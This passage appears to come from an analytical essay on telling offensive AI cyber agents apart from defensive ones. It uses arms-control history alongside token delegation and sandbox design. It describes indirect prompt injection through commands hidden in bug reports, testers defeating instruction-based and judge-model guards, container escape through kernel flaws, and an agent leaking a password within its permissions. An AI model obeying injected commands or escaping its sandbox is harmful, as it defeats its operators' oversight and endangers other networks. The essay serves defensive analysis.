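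Writing a patch takes skills that an attacker doesn't need. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that lets visitors read files outside its shared folder. An attacker needs to find only one piece of code with this mistake, while the defender has to find them all and fix them without turning off downloads, which are the server's purpose. An attacker can also confirm that an exploit works by running it, whereas a patch that blocks one exploit may still allow others.

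*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder a real repair is than a superficial one. Eleven agents were given 213 flaws to fix in C and C++ programs. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases. When the patch also had to withstand other inputs that exploited the same flaw, their success rates fell to between 75% and 82%. When the patch had to preserve the program's normal behaviour as well, they solved about half the tasks.

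One failure on an older benchmark shows why. In the Ruby interpreter mruby, a mistake in the compiler, which translates a program before it runs, made a later component misread its input and crash. An agent added a check where the crash occurred but did not fix the compiler. The reported crash disappeared, but similar operations could still cause a crash and some programs now silently gave wrong answers, problems that would not have mattered to an attacker.

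Deployment depends even less on attacking skill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where known flaws can stay unpatched for years because the equipment can't stop running, needs old software to work with other systems, or comes from a company that no longer exists. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales* that defenders lose more when an unreliable AI system fails than attackers who tolerate collateral damage. A's agent could take A's own control room offline with a bad update, so it has to be more careful than an intruder.

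### The case that they cannot be separated

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders must build agents with offensive skills. In their account, tailoring an attack to one target used to take so much expert labour that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable victims or used generic tools on many. Agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and the attacker can still profit when most of them fail. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 500 attempts.

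Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers can't prevent such attacks by making their models harmless. Attackers can retrain any model with public weights. Filtering exploits out of the training data doesn't help much, because a model that reasons well about code can work out an attack for itself. Defenders therefore have to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. Zhuo and colleagues think tools that only detect flaws are bad at this, so defenders need agents that attempt the attacks.

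A real campaign supports the claim that AI models' skill at attacking comes with their general skill. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude Code, which was not built for attack, carried out 80–90% of the operation.

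Zhuo and colleagues recommend something milder than their title suggests. They would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real networks, and use what those agents learn to train "defensive-only" agents that detect, diagnose and repair flaws. Their argument therefore shows at most that someone on the defending side needs offensive skill, not that the agent on A's network does. Their plan still might not reassure B, because A would own a trained attacker and B would have to trust the range to contain it. The defensive-only agent would also need to find flaws, which is the skill that offense and defense share most. Zhuo and colleagues propose such agents but don't test one.

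*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a forum post about AI systems that might threaten humanity's survival, goes further. It holds that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against, so that it could do the same damage if it had the same resources. The post gives three reasons:

- Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of the system they are fighting over.
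- Both have to search for weak points.
- A lopsided conflict still contains evenly matched fights. An army fighting guerrillas needs soldiers who can shoot, just as the guerrillas do.

The author admits that the thesis is not well argued and may be too strong. It also concerns a defender that must hold out indefinitely against a threat to everyone. A only has to protect one network, which it can restore from backups if an attack succeeds, so it may manage with much less.

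### The case for partial separation

The same post contains a good counterargument. An attacker has to show that a flaw exists, while a defender has to ensure that none does, which doesn't require searching for flaws one by one. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property, can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. On the file server, engineers could route every request through one component and prove that this component never reaches outside the shared folder, without having to find or exploit the faulty pieces of code. But the post gives no evidence about how much software this method could protect, and a proof covers only the property that someone thought to state.

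Defence and attack are easier to separate by what an agent can connect to and how much it does without human approval. In CWE-bench, each agent worked for up to an hour in an isolated container that could connect only to the AI model itself, and the leading agents still found and repaired most of the flaws. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The institute stressed that this showed success only against small, weakly defended networks. An intruding agent has to move between machines, which it can't do from inside such a container, and decide what to do next as it learns about the network. A repair agent could wait for an engineer to approve each patch before continuing.

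Isolation stops A's agent from attacking B directly, but the agent can still help A's staff prepare an attack. It can write an exploit inside a container, and the staff can then copy the exploit out and use it.

### What the evaluations can settle

CWE-bench is the most demanding of these repair tests. For its 250 tasks, the researchers planted flaws in real open-source software. They told each agent what the software did and what threats it faced, but not the kind, location or number of flaws. A patch passed only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and left the software's original functions working. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. With four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once. All eleven agents failed the same twenty tasks.

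Progress on easier tests has been very fast, though part of it is illusory. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported a best patching result of 22.3% on the SEC-bench benchmark. By September, Shen and colleagues had measured 97.3% for OpenAI's programming agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, SEC-bench checks a patch against only one crashing input, and the vulnerabilities it uses are public. About a quarter of the patches from the agents that Shen and colleagues studied closely resembled fixes that human developers had already published.

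These results support the idea that repair is a distinct skill, but that does little to reassure B that A's agent can't attack. The drop from 97% to about half in PatchBench shows that agents can be good at dealing with a crash and bad at repairing the program. To support a defensive profile, researchers would have to find an agent that repairs well and exploits badly. The forum post suggests that such agents may be rare, because defenders tend to need skills that attackers lack, such as tracking suspects, while the opposite is less common. If so, a defender's skills include most of an attacker's, and adding defensive skill doesn't make the agent less dangerous.

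Contests between agents have not settled whether offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart either. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, attacked and defended in 23 experiments. The most common result was a 200–200 draw, in which neither team captured anything and both kept their services running. How well the defenders did relative to the attackers depended on whether success required them to keep services available and stop the attack completely. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), models competed directly, and each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent on every machine. Between 40% and 50% of the matches were ties. Ties are weak evidence about whether a model could have one skill without the other, but the agents on a team differed only in their assigned jobs and the systems they worked on, not in the skills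 of the underlying model.

A better test would train a model only for repair and then measure how well it exploits the same flaws, but safeguards can make even those results hard to interpret. CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for instance through a safety filter. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter wrongly blocked a repair request as an attack. The same ambiguity affects later attempts to prove that a model lacks an offensive skill.

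### Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions

Even if experts could tell offensive skills from defensive ones, B would have to be able to see the difference from outside, and A would have to allow the inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study this problem in arms control between states. They borrow Jervis's idea of distinguishability but ask whether outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. The answer depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop them differently, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

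Their second dimension is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration makes monitoring more dangerous for the state under inspection, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with various forms of verification. | Warships and aircraft. States reached agreements but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
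| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006. States considered limits but agreed on none. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but consider them too risky to allow. They expect AI to fall into this zone. Any sign that a system is military would probably lie deep in its code, and states would fear that even a limited look at that code could expose other military or commercial secrets.

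Their theory concerns states, so applying their test to A's agent is an inference, but the agent does badly on most of it. A guard agent and an attacking agent can run the same model, and A might convert one into the other by changing its permissions. Inspection would also be risky for A, because the logs and network maps that show what the agent protects would help B plan an attack if B turned out to be greedy.

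Offensive and defensive agents could be easier to tell apart by how they are deployed, and the history of rockets suggests that this may be enough. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections on the ground, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the underlying technology was still much the same, but space rockets and missiles were deployed in visibly different ways. Space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while missiles stood in hardened silos. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

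Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. An agent allowed to connect to B's machines to test them for flaws would pose much the same problem for B.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities. A and B could agree that neither company's agent may connect to the other's machines, and each could check its own logs without inspecting the other's agent. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. B might also see an intrusion without being able to tell that A was behind it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect offensive agents to vary their methods, blend in with legitimate agents and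 spread their actions across several models and providers.

### Biology and persuasion

Offensive and defensive skills are at least as hard to separate in biology, and the stakes are higher. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards, as molecular biology spread through civilian industry. States banned biological weapons but set up no procedure for verifying the ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Some AI models also have both uses. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It can help researchers discover treatments but might also help someone design a harmful agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers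 currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

A defender in biology also can't protect people as quickly as A can patch a server. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, which outsiders can monitor in addition to the model. An assistant that only answers questions has a different capability profile from an agent that can order materials and run laboratory equipment, even if both know the same biology.

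Persuasion has no such physical step. Corsi and colleagues observe that people can make disinformation with fairly accessible tools, while countering it takes more coordination and constant adaptation. Detecting a faked video is a different task from making one, so some purely defensive tools are possible. But a defensive agent that has to change people's minds, for example by talking them out of a false rumour, needs the same skill as the agent that spread the rumour. An outsider can more easily check whom the agent may contact, whether it must identify itself as an AI, and whether it may start a conversation or only answer one.

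### Drawing the line around use

Suppose company A's agent finds a flaw in mail software that company B also runs. Finding the flaw takes the same skill whether the agent then repairs A's server, reports the problem to the software's maker or breaks into B. These uses differ in which machines the agent can reach, what it may do to them, and what condition must hold before it may act. Corsi and colleagues similarly consider AI in general mostly neutral between attack and defence until people decide how to develop, deploy and control it.

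Limits on use also meet the separation condition more easily than limits on skill. In the earlier example, B's trust was worth 20 to A, and a security-seeking A lost only 5 by giving up the ability to break into outside machines. Suppose A instead had to give up its agent's ability to find flaws, and a security-seeking A would lose 25 because flaws in its own network would go unrepaired. Even a security-seeking A would then refuse. Limits on permissions, reach and triggers can leave the shared skill intact and remove mainly what an attacker wants.

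The weakness of defensive profiles is that they can be reversed quickly. If the model still has the skills to attack, its operator may only need to change a setting to use a defensive agent for offense.

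## Designs that work only on home ground or under attack

If only a setting makes A's agent defensive, A can change the setting. A sturdier design would keep the agent strong at home and make that strength hard to use anywhere else. A group of European soldiers and scientists tried to do this for tanks in the 1980s. Another idea from that decade was a weapon that could go anywhere but fire only after someone attacked its owner. Both ideas were about armies, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

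### The spider in the web

In the 1980s, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across the border between East and West Germany. NATO planned to meet an invasion partly by counterattacking into the enemy's rear. *After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990) argues that this plan was dangerous in a crisis. Many of NATO's armoured units would have had to move 50 kilometres or more east to reach their positions, and Moscow could easily have mistaken the move for the start of an invasion.

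Non-offensive defence was a family of plans for armies that could stop an invasion but not carry one out. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes a detailed plan for West Germany from the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS), a European group that Unterseher chaired. The Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker named the plan the "spider in the web".

The web would consist of 450 infantry battalions, or about 300,000 West German soldiers, split into small teams that would each hold one patch of ground. A belt of sensors and minefields 14 kilometres deep would run along the border, with up to 72 kilometres of web behind it. The rear half of the web would have twice as many battalions as the front half. Because the teams would be scattered, an attacker would find few targets worth a surprise strike.

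The spider would consist of 150 mobile battalions of tanks, armoured infantry and antitank cavalry, 80 of them from West Germany's allies. With their artillery and supply troops they would number about 200,000. These units would get from the web much of what an army normally carries with it:

- Supplies would come from many small hidden depots.
- Orders and reports of enemy movements would travel through underground cables.
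- Minefields and other obstacles would protect the units, and electronic jamming would make them harder to find.

An invader would first run into the mines and come under artillery fire. The web teams would then slow the attack and force it into a bottleneck, where the mobile units could strike its flanks and cut it off. According to Conetta and Knight, SAS analysts calculated in 1988 that this would defeat any likely attack within 35 to 45 kilometres of the border.

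A tank battalion that crossed into East Germany would leave the depots, cables and obstacles behind. Grin and Unterseher conclude that the spider could not operate outside the web, which makes the plan "unambiguously defensive". Conetta and Knight make the slightly weaker claim that the spider's offensive potential would quickly diminish outside the web. This is easier to believe, because a state that wanted to invade could build supply columns and buy radios.

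A simulation that Conetta and Knight cite also raises doubts about how much the spider depends on its web. Web infantry fighting alone wore down three Soviet regiments in succession before they could advance 80 kilometres. A mobile cavalry regiment with artillery support but no web did the same within 20 kilometres. The regiment was defending, so the result doesn't show that it could have invaded anyone, but it did fight effectively without the web. Conetta and Knight accept that the SAS plan still needed many field trials and simulations.

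The plan would also have left about 2,350 tanks in West Germany. To see what made the plan defensive, Soviet observers would have had to find out how those tanks got their supplies and information, because a count alone would not have shown it.

Related plans made the tanks less dependent. Albrecht von Müller proposed a zone of light infantry 25 kilometres deep, with NATO's heavy armour behind it, more spread out than before but not much smaller. Conetta and Knight object that such a thin layer would do little to reassure anyone who feared an attack across the border.

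One criticism of the web was that massed artillery could blast a corridor through it. Conetta and Knight reply with a rough calculation. According to Soviet tables, a battalion spread over 7 square kilometres would lose 3% of its soldiers for every 100 tons of shells. A web battalion near the border would cover 144 square kilometres, so they assumed it would lose 0.7% per 100 tons. An attacker would then need almost 4,300 tons to cause losses of 30%, the level that usually puts a battalion out of action. Conetta and Knight call the 0.7% conservative, but they supported the plan and assumed the figure rather than measuring it.

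NATO would also lose the ability to counterattack into Warsaw Pact territory. Grin and Unterseher accept this loss because a counterattack would have risked nuclear retaliation. Their reason doesn't apply to companies. If A's agent can work only on A's own systems, A can block an attack but can't shut down the server it comes from, and A may consider that a real sacrifice.

### An agent that depends on its own network

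The following design for A's agent is only an illustration. A would build the agent so that it relied on things that exist nowhere but in A's network:

| Spider in the web | Version for A's agent |
|---|---|
| Infantry and sensors report where the invader is | Monitoring programs on A's machines report suspicious activity |
| Soldiers know the terrain | The agent can consult a current map of A's network and a record of normal activity |
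| Hidden depots hold the supplies | The tools for isolating and repairing machines sit on A's servers |
| The web stops at the border | Only A's machines accept the agent's login credentials |

Suppose someone logs in to one of A's servers at an odd hour. The agent compares the login with the record, finds the server on the map and uses its credentials to disconnect the server. On B's network the agent would have no record, no map and no tools, and B's machines would reject its credentials. An agent confined to a sandbox might work just as well outside it. A would gain much less by releasing this agent, provided that it does depend on its surroundings.

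A language model may not depend much on home advantages such as network maps and records. Unlike a tank, which stops without fuel, a model keeps its knowledge of how to break into computers wherever it runs. Human intruders also tend to start without a map of the network or a password. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed their simulated intrusion without a friendly network. An agent built on either model might defend A better with A's map and records, yet still be able to attack B without them.

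Armed forces differ in the same way. CNAS (2016), a think tank in Washington, describes states that use digital networks to improve their operations without fully depending on them. A radar station in such a state might receive targeting information from elsewhere but could still find targets by itself if the link failed.

B could ask for a test of whether A's agent depends on its home network or is merely assisted by it. Evaluators would put the agent on an unfamiliar network without its usual support and measure how often it broke in. B could take the dependence seriously if the agent succeeded in 2% of attempts. If it succeeded in 60%, it would be a capable attacker even without A's network, and the design should not reassure B, even if that network made the agent a better defender.

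A could make the agent more dependent on its home network by building it on a small model trained mainly on A's own logs and tools. Such a model would probably be worse at finding new flaws, so A would reassure B but be less well protected. If A were greedy, it might also copy the tools to another network in minutes. An army that wanted to free its tanks from the web would have to build depots and supply columns, which takes much longer and is easier to see.

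### Weapons that fire only under attack

A designer could also tie a weapon's use to an event rather than a place. Patell and Guest trace this idea to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler observed that defence has usually required weapons that are also useful for attack, but he thought technology might change this. An "active shield" is a weapon with a built-in constraint that limits or prevents offensive use, for instance by letting it fire only in response to aggression. An owner with only such weapons could not strike first but could still hit back at an attacker's territory, which the spider could not do.

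One of Patell and Guest's three requirements for active shields is that rivals must be confident that the weapon really is an active shield. An inspection on the day it enters service would not be enough, because the owner might later remove the constraint or build replacements without it. Replacements would be especially hard to rule out for an AI agent, because its owner can copy it in minutes.

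Active shields must also make up a large enough share of the owner's arsenal, because otherwise the owner could attack with the rest. If A ran ten agents and put this constraint on nine, B would still need to know what the tenth could do alone. But the constraints don't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest think rivals would already behave differently if a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail.

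Finally, neither side should be able to deceive the shield about whether an attack has happened. An owner that wanted to strike first could stage an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. A rival could try to hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. Each side would also have a reason to negotiate for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

Patell and Guest discuss the reverse mechanism, "automatic degradation", in which a device locks or destroys important assets of a state that strikes first, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. A rival would then gain by faking an attack instead of hiding one. Hiding an attack may only require jamming a signal, which is often easier than forging an authenticated message to fake one. But if the device relies on physical sensors such as radar, a false alarm may be easier to cause than a missed attack.

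### Why a location is easier to check than an attack

Some weapons could be restricted by location alone, using a geofence that disables them outside a permitted area or inside a forbidden one. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace even though its target was within range. Such a missile only has to detect where it is, whereas an active shield has to detect whether it has been attacked.

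It is easier to test whether a device works only in a certain place than whether it works only under attack. Two governments can draw a line on a map, carry a test device across it and see whether it locks. To recognise an attack, a device has to classify what other people are doing and identify who they are. The governments would have to agree on whether jamming a satellite or massing troops at a border counts as an attack, and they couldn't stage a realistic war to test the device.

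Attacks are also rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in a thousand. If real attacks come once in ten years, it will raise between three and four false alarms for every real attack.

Foresight Institute's chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* recounts one such error. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely detected five American nuclear missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, ignored the alarm. An active shield that relied on the same system would have unlocked its weapons.

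Location checks can fail too, for example if someone fakes the satellite signals that a device uses to navigate. Patell and Guest therefore expect geofences to reduce the problem of deception without removing it. The simpler check also restricts the owner more. A missile that can't enter a rival's airspace can't be used to retaliate there, so a state that relied on such missiles would have to deter attacks by other means.

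AI agents make both questions harder. An agent identifies its location from the names and addresses its network supplies, so A's staff could mislead it by labeling B's machines as A's own. Credentials that only A's machines accept are safer, because B's machines will reject them even if the agent has been misled.

A trigger would be even easier to abuse. Suppose A's agent may disable an outside machine only while that machine is attacking A. A third company could break into one of B's servers and attack A from there. A's agent would then disable B's server, even though the trigger had worked as designed. If A wanted to gain at B's expense, it could arrange the attack itself.

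### Locks and who holds the key

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest see them as evidence that states can credibly lock weapons, but only as a partial precedent. The locks stop an individual officer from launching a weapon, but not the military as a whole.

A similar lock on A's agent might require a code from A's managers before the agent could act outside A's network. That would protect B from a rogue employee of A, but not from the managers. A could restrain the managers by letting an independent party hold a second code. B would then have to trust only that party to refuse an unjustified request, but A might wait too long for the second code during a real attack. This two-code version is inferred from the nuclear locks.

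The Foresight Institute chapter describes a design in which no single party holds the key. A network of active shields watches for dangerous technology, and the shields also monitor one another. If one goes rogue, the others must be able to gather enough force to stop it, so nobody would have to assume that any one shield was incorruptible. But monitoring biotechnology or nanotechnology this way might require almost unimaginable surveillance, which the chapter describes as appalling. The arrangement would also fail if most of the shields had the same flaw, as they might if they all ran the same AI model.

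### Whether restraint leaves a state exposed

Even if a design removes the means of attack, a state that accepts it might not be able to show its motives safely. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states usually can't, because actions that reveal good intentions often make a state more vulnerable to aggressors.

Montgomery argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when outsiders can tell defence from attack and neither has the advantage. On this account, reassurance is harder in Jervis's World 4, where outsiders can also tell the two apart but defence has the advantage, even though that world looks like the best place for it. All states there, including greedy ones, have reason to acquire defensive forces, so having them proves little, and a state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from greedy ones.

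Jervis's measure of how much defence it takes to offset a given attacking force helps to explain the exception. The figures here are invented. Suppose a rival has spent $100 million on attacking forces:

| Cost of defending against them | What a security-seeking state can show |
|---|---|
| $300 million | Little that is safe. If it gives up its own attacking forces, it may not be able to afford enough defence. |
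| $100 million | A good deal. It can replace attacking forces with defensive ones and stay as safe as before, while a greedy state would lose its chance to expand. |
| $30 million | Little with a small step. Greedy states buy the cheap defences too, and giving up a few attacking weapons that would achieve little anyway proves almost nothing. |

Montgomery and Jervis disagree less than it seems, because Jervis was mainly asking when states would be safe, while Montgomery asks when they can learn each other's motives. When defence is easy, B may never find out whether A is greedy, but B loses less by guessing wrong.

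### Khrushchev and Gorbachev

Montgomery illustrates the argument with three cases, including the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain depended on its fleet to protect its shipping, so it could not have made large cuts to reassure Germany without risking its supplies.

Another is the series of troop cuts made by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In 1956 the Soviet government announced a cut of 1.2 million soldiers. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, was unimpressed and said he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced another cut of 1.2 million, about a third of the armed forces. Many senior Soviet officers opposed his reforms, and their opposition grew in 1961 when the United States began preparing to fight large wars without nuclear weapons. Khrushchev suspended the second cut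 that summer, during the crisis over Berlin.

Khrushchev's troop cuts were enormous, but he was replacing the soldiers with nuclear missiles, so the cuts revealed little about what the Soviet Union could still do to its enemies. An arsenal in which only some of the weapons are active shields has much the same shortcoming.

At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 troops within two years. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) lists the cuts that mattered most for an invasion of Western Europe. The Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, withdraw and disband six tank divisions, and pull out units trained to land troops and cross rivers under fire. Gorbachev also promised to reorganise the remaining forces there for defence.

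The speech astonished leaders in both alliances, according to Knight. The Soviet military remained sceptical of defensive restructuring, and in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new US national security adviser, suggested that Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. Western analysts had warned before the speech that withdrawn Soviet forces could return fairly easily.

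Gorbachev also had an economic reason to cut his forces. Knight puts Soviet military spending at 15–25% of the country's output, and Snyder (1988) attributes the changes in Soviet foreign policy partly to the need to reform the economy. A greedy state running out of money might also have sent half a million soldiers home. The choice of units was better evidence of defensive intent than the total, because a state that only wanted to save money could have cut infantry or garrisons at home, and one that still hoped to invade would have tried to keep its tanks and river-crossing units in Germany.

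### The reply from advocates of restructuring

Earlier work by supporters of non-offensive defence contains an answer to Montgomery. A state can restructure its forces so that it becomes harder to invade while losing the ability to attack, whereas merely cutting them would make it weaker. Conetta and Knight estimated that about 100 West German web battalions in the American sectors would let the United States withdraw at least a third of its mechanised force there. West Germany could also call up the web infantry in a crisis without alarming anyone, since those units could hardly move.

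Advocates also wanted states to limit the danger by taking small steps. Knight describes a 1987 paper in which Unterseher and Walter Romberg, an East German mathematician, proposed limited cuts that one side would begin alone and the other would match. If the other side did nothing, the first would have lost only a little. But a greedy state would also lose little by copying a small step.

These ideas reached Moscow. From January 1987, a Soviet diplomat in Bonn met Unterseher for lunch and collected his unpublished papers. The historian Matthew Evangelista interviewed the Soviet scholar Andrei Kokoshin in 1990 and reported that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced Kokoshin, who was then supplying policy analyses to the Soviet leadership. Knight, a friend and collaborator of Unterseher, thinks the work probably helped shape the details of Gorbachev's decision, but found no clear evidence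 that Kokoshin had briefed Gorbachev in person.

The advocates' reply addresses neighbours' vulnerability better than their uncertainty about a state's motives. A greedy state might also build a web if it made the country much safer, so its neighbours would still not know what it wanted. But they would have less to fear while its tanks depended on the web. The SAS plan was never tested in this way. In May 1990 Conetta and Knight wrote that non-offensive defence was still not on NATO's public agenda, and that several Western militaries still favoured attacks deep into enemy territory.

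## Scoped permissions and sandboxes

Most companies take a general-purpose model and restrict it from outside with permissions and a sandbox. Few would build an agent that stops working when it leaves their network. Permissions and sandboxes are cheap and widely available, so they are probably the first thing A would show B.

### How an agent receives authority

Suppose an engineer at A wants an agent to repair a program. If the engineer hands over a personal password, the agent can do everything the engineer can. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose something narrower. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without learning their airline password. Their design uses three tokens, which are small digital documents with signatures that reveal any tampering:

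- The user's ID token identifies the engineer.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the engineer signs, refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether the engineer has revoked it.

Expiry and revocation each make up for a weakness in the other. Revoking a permission stops a misbehaving agent at once, but only at services that check whether the permission has been revoked. Expiry works even if nobody notices the misbehaviour, so an agent can misuse a one-hour permission for at most an hour.

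Many companies haven't taken even the first step. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If A's agents all use one key, A can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest, and it can't tell from its logs which agent did what.

Agents also pass parts of a job to other agents. The permissions they pass on should only get narrower with each handover, and *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires this. Narrowing permissions is inconvenient in ordinary OAuth. *AIP* (2026), a rival proposal, points out that only the server that issues OAuth tokens can narrow them, so an agent has to contact that server before each handover.

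Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, avoid these trips by using macaroons, a kind of token that any holder can restrict. Suppose a manager agent may use project records, and it wants a database agent to read them but not change them. Each restriction adds a link to a chain of codes:

code₀ = H(secret, "request 123")

code₁ = H(code₀, "projects only")

code₂ = H(code₁, "read only")

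The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The database agent receives the list of restrictions and code₂. It can add a restriction by applying H again, but it would need code₁ to remove "read only", and it can't work out code₁ from code₂. The issuer has the secret, so it can repeat the calculation and reject a token whose final code doesn't match. Veski and colleagues found that narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than doing it through OAuth.

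Permissions that can only be narrowed are little help if they start out too broad. CAPMAS chooses the initial permissions by comparing the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions, and it retrieved the right set for about 90% of test requests. Long chains of services are also a problem because, according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who first granted it.

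### Why limits work better outside the model

The agent may not follow an instruction from A's engineer to stay out of other repositories (collections of a program's code), because a language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. An attacker can hide a command in a bug report, and the model may obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When the agent asks to open a file, an ordinary program compares the request with a list of rules and allows or refuses it. A bug report may lead the model to request a file the rules forbid, but the program will still refuse the request.

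NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's security testers attacked several agents over six months. The most common protection they met was an instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge, and they could reliably defeat both. Tight network limits slowed them much more. NVIDIA offers its own sandbox, so it has an interest in reporting this, but South and colleagues also conclude that natural-language limits are too unreliable to stand alone. They suggest letting a model translate a request such as "read the files for this project but not the financial folders" into formal rules, which the user then checks.

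The rules should also apply to each action separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking every tool call when it happens, because an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for a particular request. Without this check, an agent with wide access could fetch a salary file for someone who has no right to see it.

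### What a sandbox restricts

Permissions cover what the agent asks its tools to do. Once it can run code, that code may try things that no tool offers, so it needs a sandbox around it. NVIDIA's recommendations cover most of the layers in this table:

| What the sandbox restricts | Typical rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Programs can read and write only in one working folder | The operating system |
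| Processes | Programs can't see or control others on the machine, and stop after a set time | A container or virtual machine |
| Network | All connections fail except those on a short list | A firewall outside the sandbox |
| Passwords and keys | The agent never holds them, and a separate program uses them on its behalf | A secrets manager |

The strength of a sandbox depends on what it shares with its surroundings. Containers on the same machine share the core of the operating system, called the kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack. A program inside either kind of sandbox can't change its restrictions unless it exploits a flaw in one of the shared parts.

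### A patching agent with one hour to work

Suppose A wants an agent to fix a flaw in the software that reads its electricity meters. At two o'clock an engineer issues this grant:

| Part of the grant | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Patching agent 7, acting for the engineer on duty |
| Read | The meter software's repository |
| Run | Tests on a copy of that software, with no network connection |
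| Write | Proposed changes to that repository, which take effect only if an engineer accepts them |
| Expiry | Three o'clock, or earlier if the engineer revokes the grant |
| Delegation | Helper agents may receive some of these permissions but no others |

If the enforcement works, the agent cannot:

- open A's other repositories, its customer records or its stored passwords
- connect to B's machines, or to anything else, from the test environment
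- accept its own changes or install them on a live meter
- keep working after three o'clock
- give a helper agent more access than it has

This is safe for most purposes, but permission to run tests lets the agent run almost anything within the sandbox, because tests are programs and the agent can write new ones.

Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. Suppose someone left a password in the repository by mistake. The agent has permission to read the repository and describe its proposed changes, so it can copy the password into a description that far more people can see. It could also propose a repair that contains a new weakness. If a hurried engineer accepts the repair, the weakness ends up on live meters, outside the sandbox, even though the agent never exceeded its permissions.

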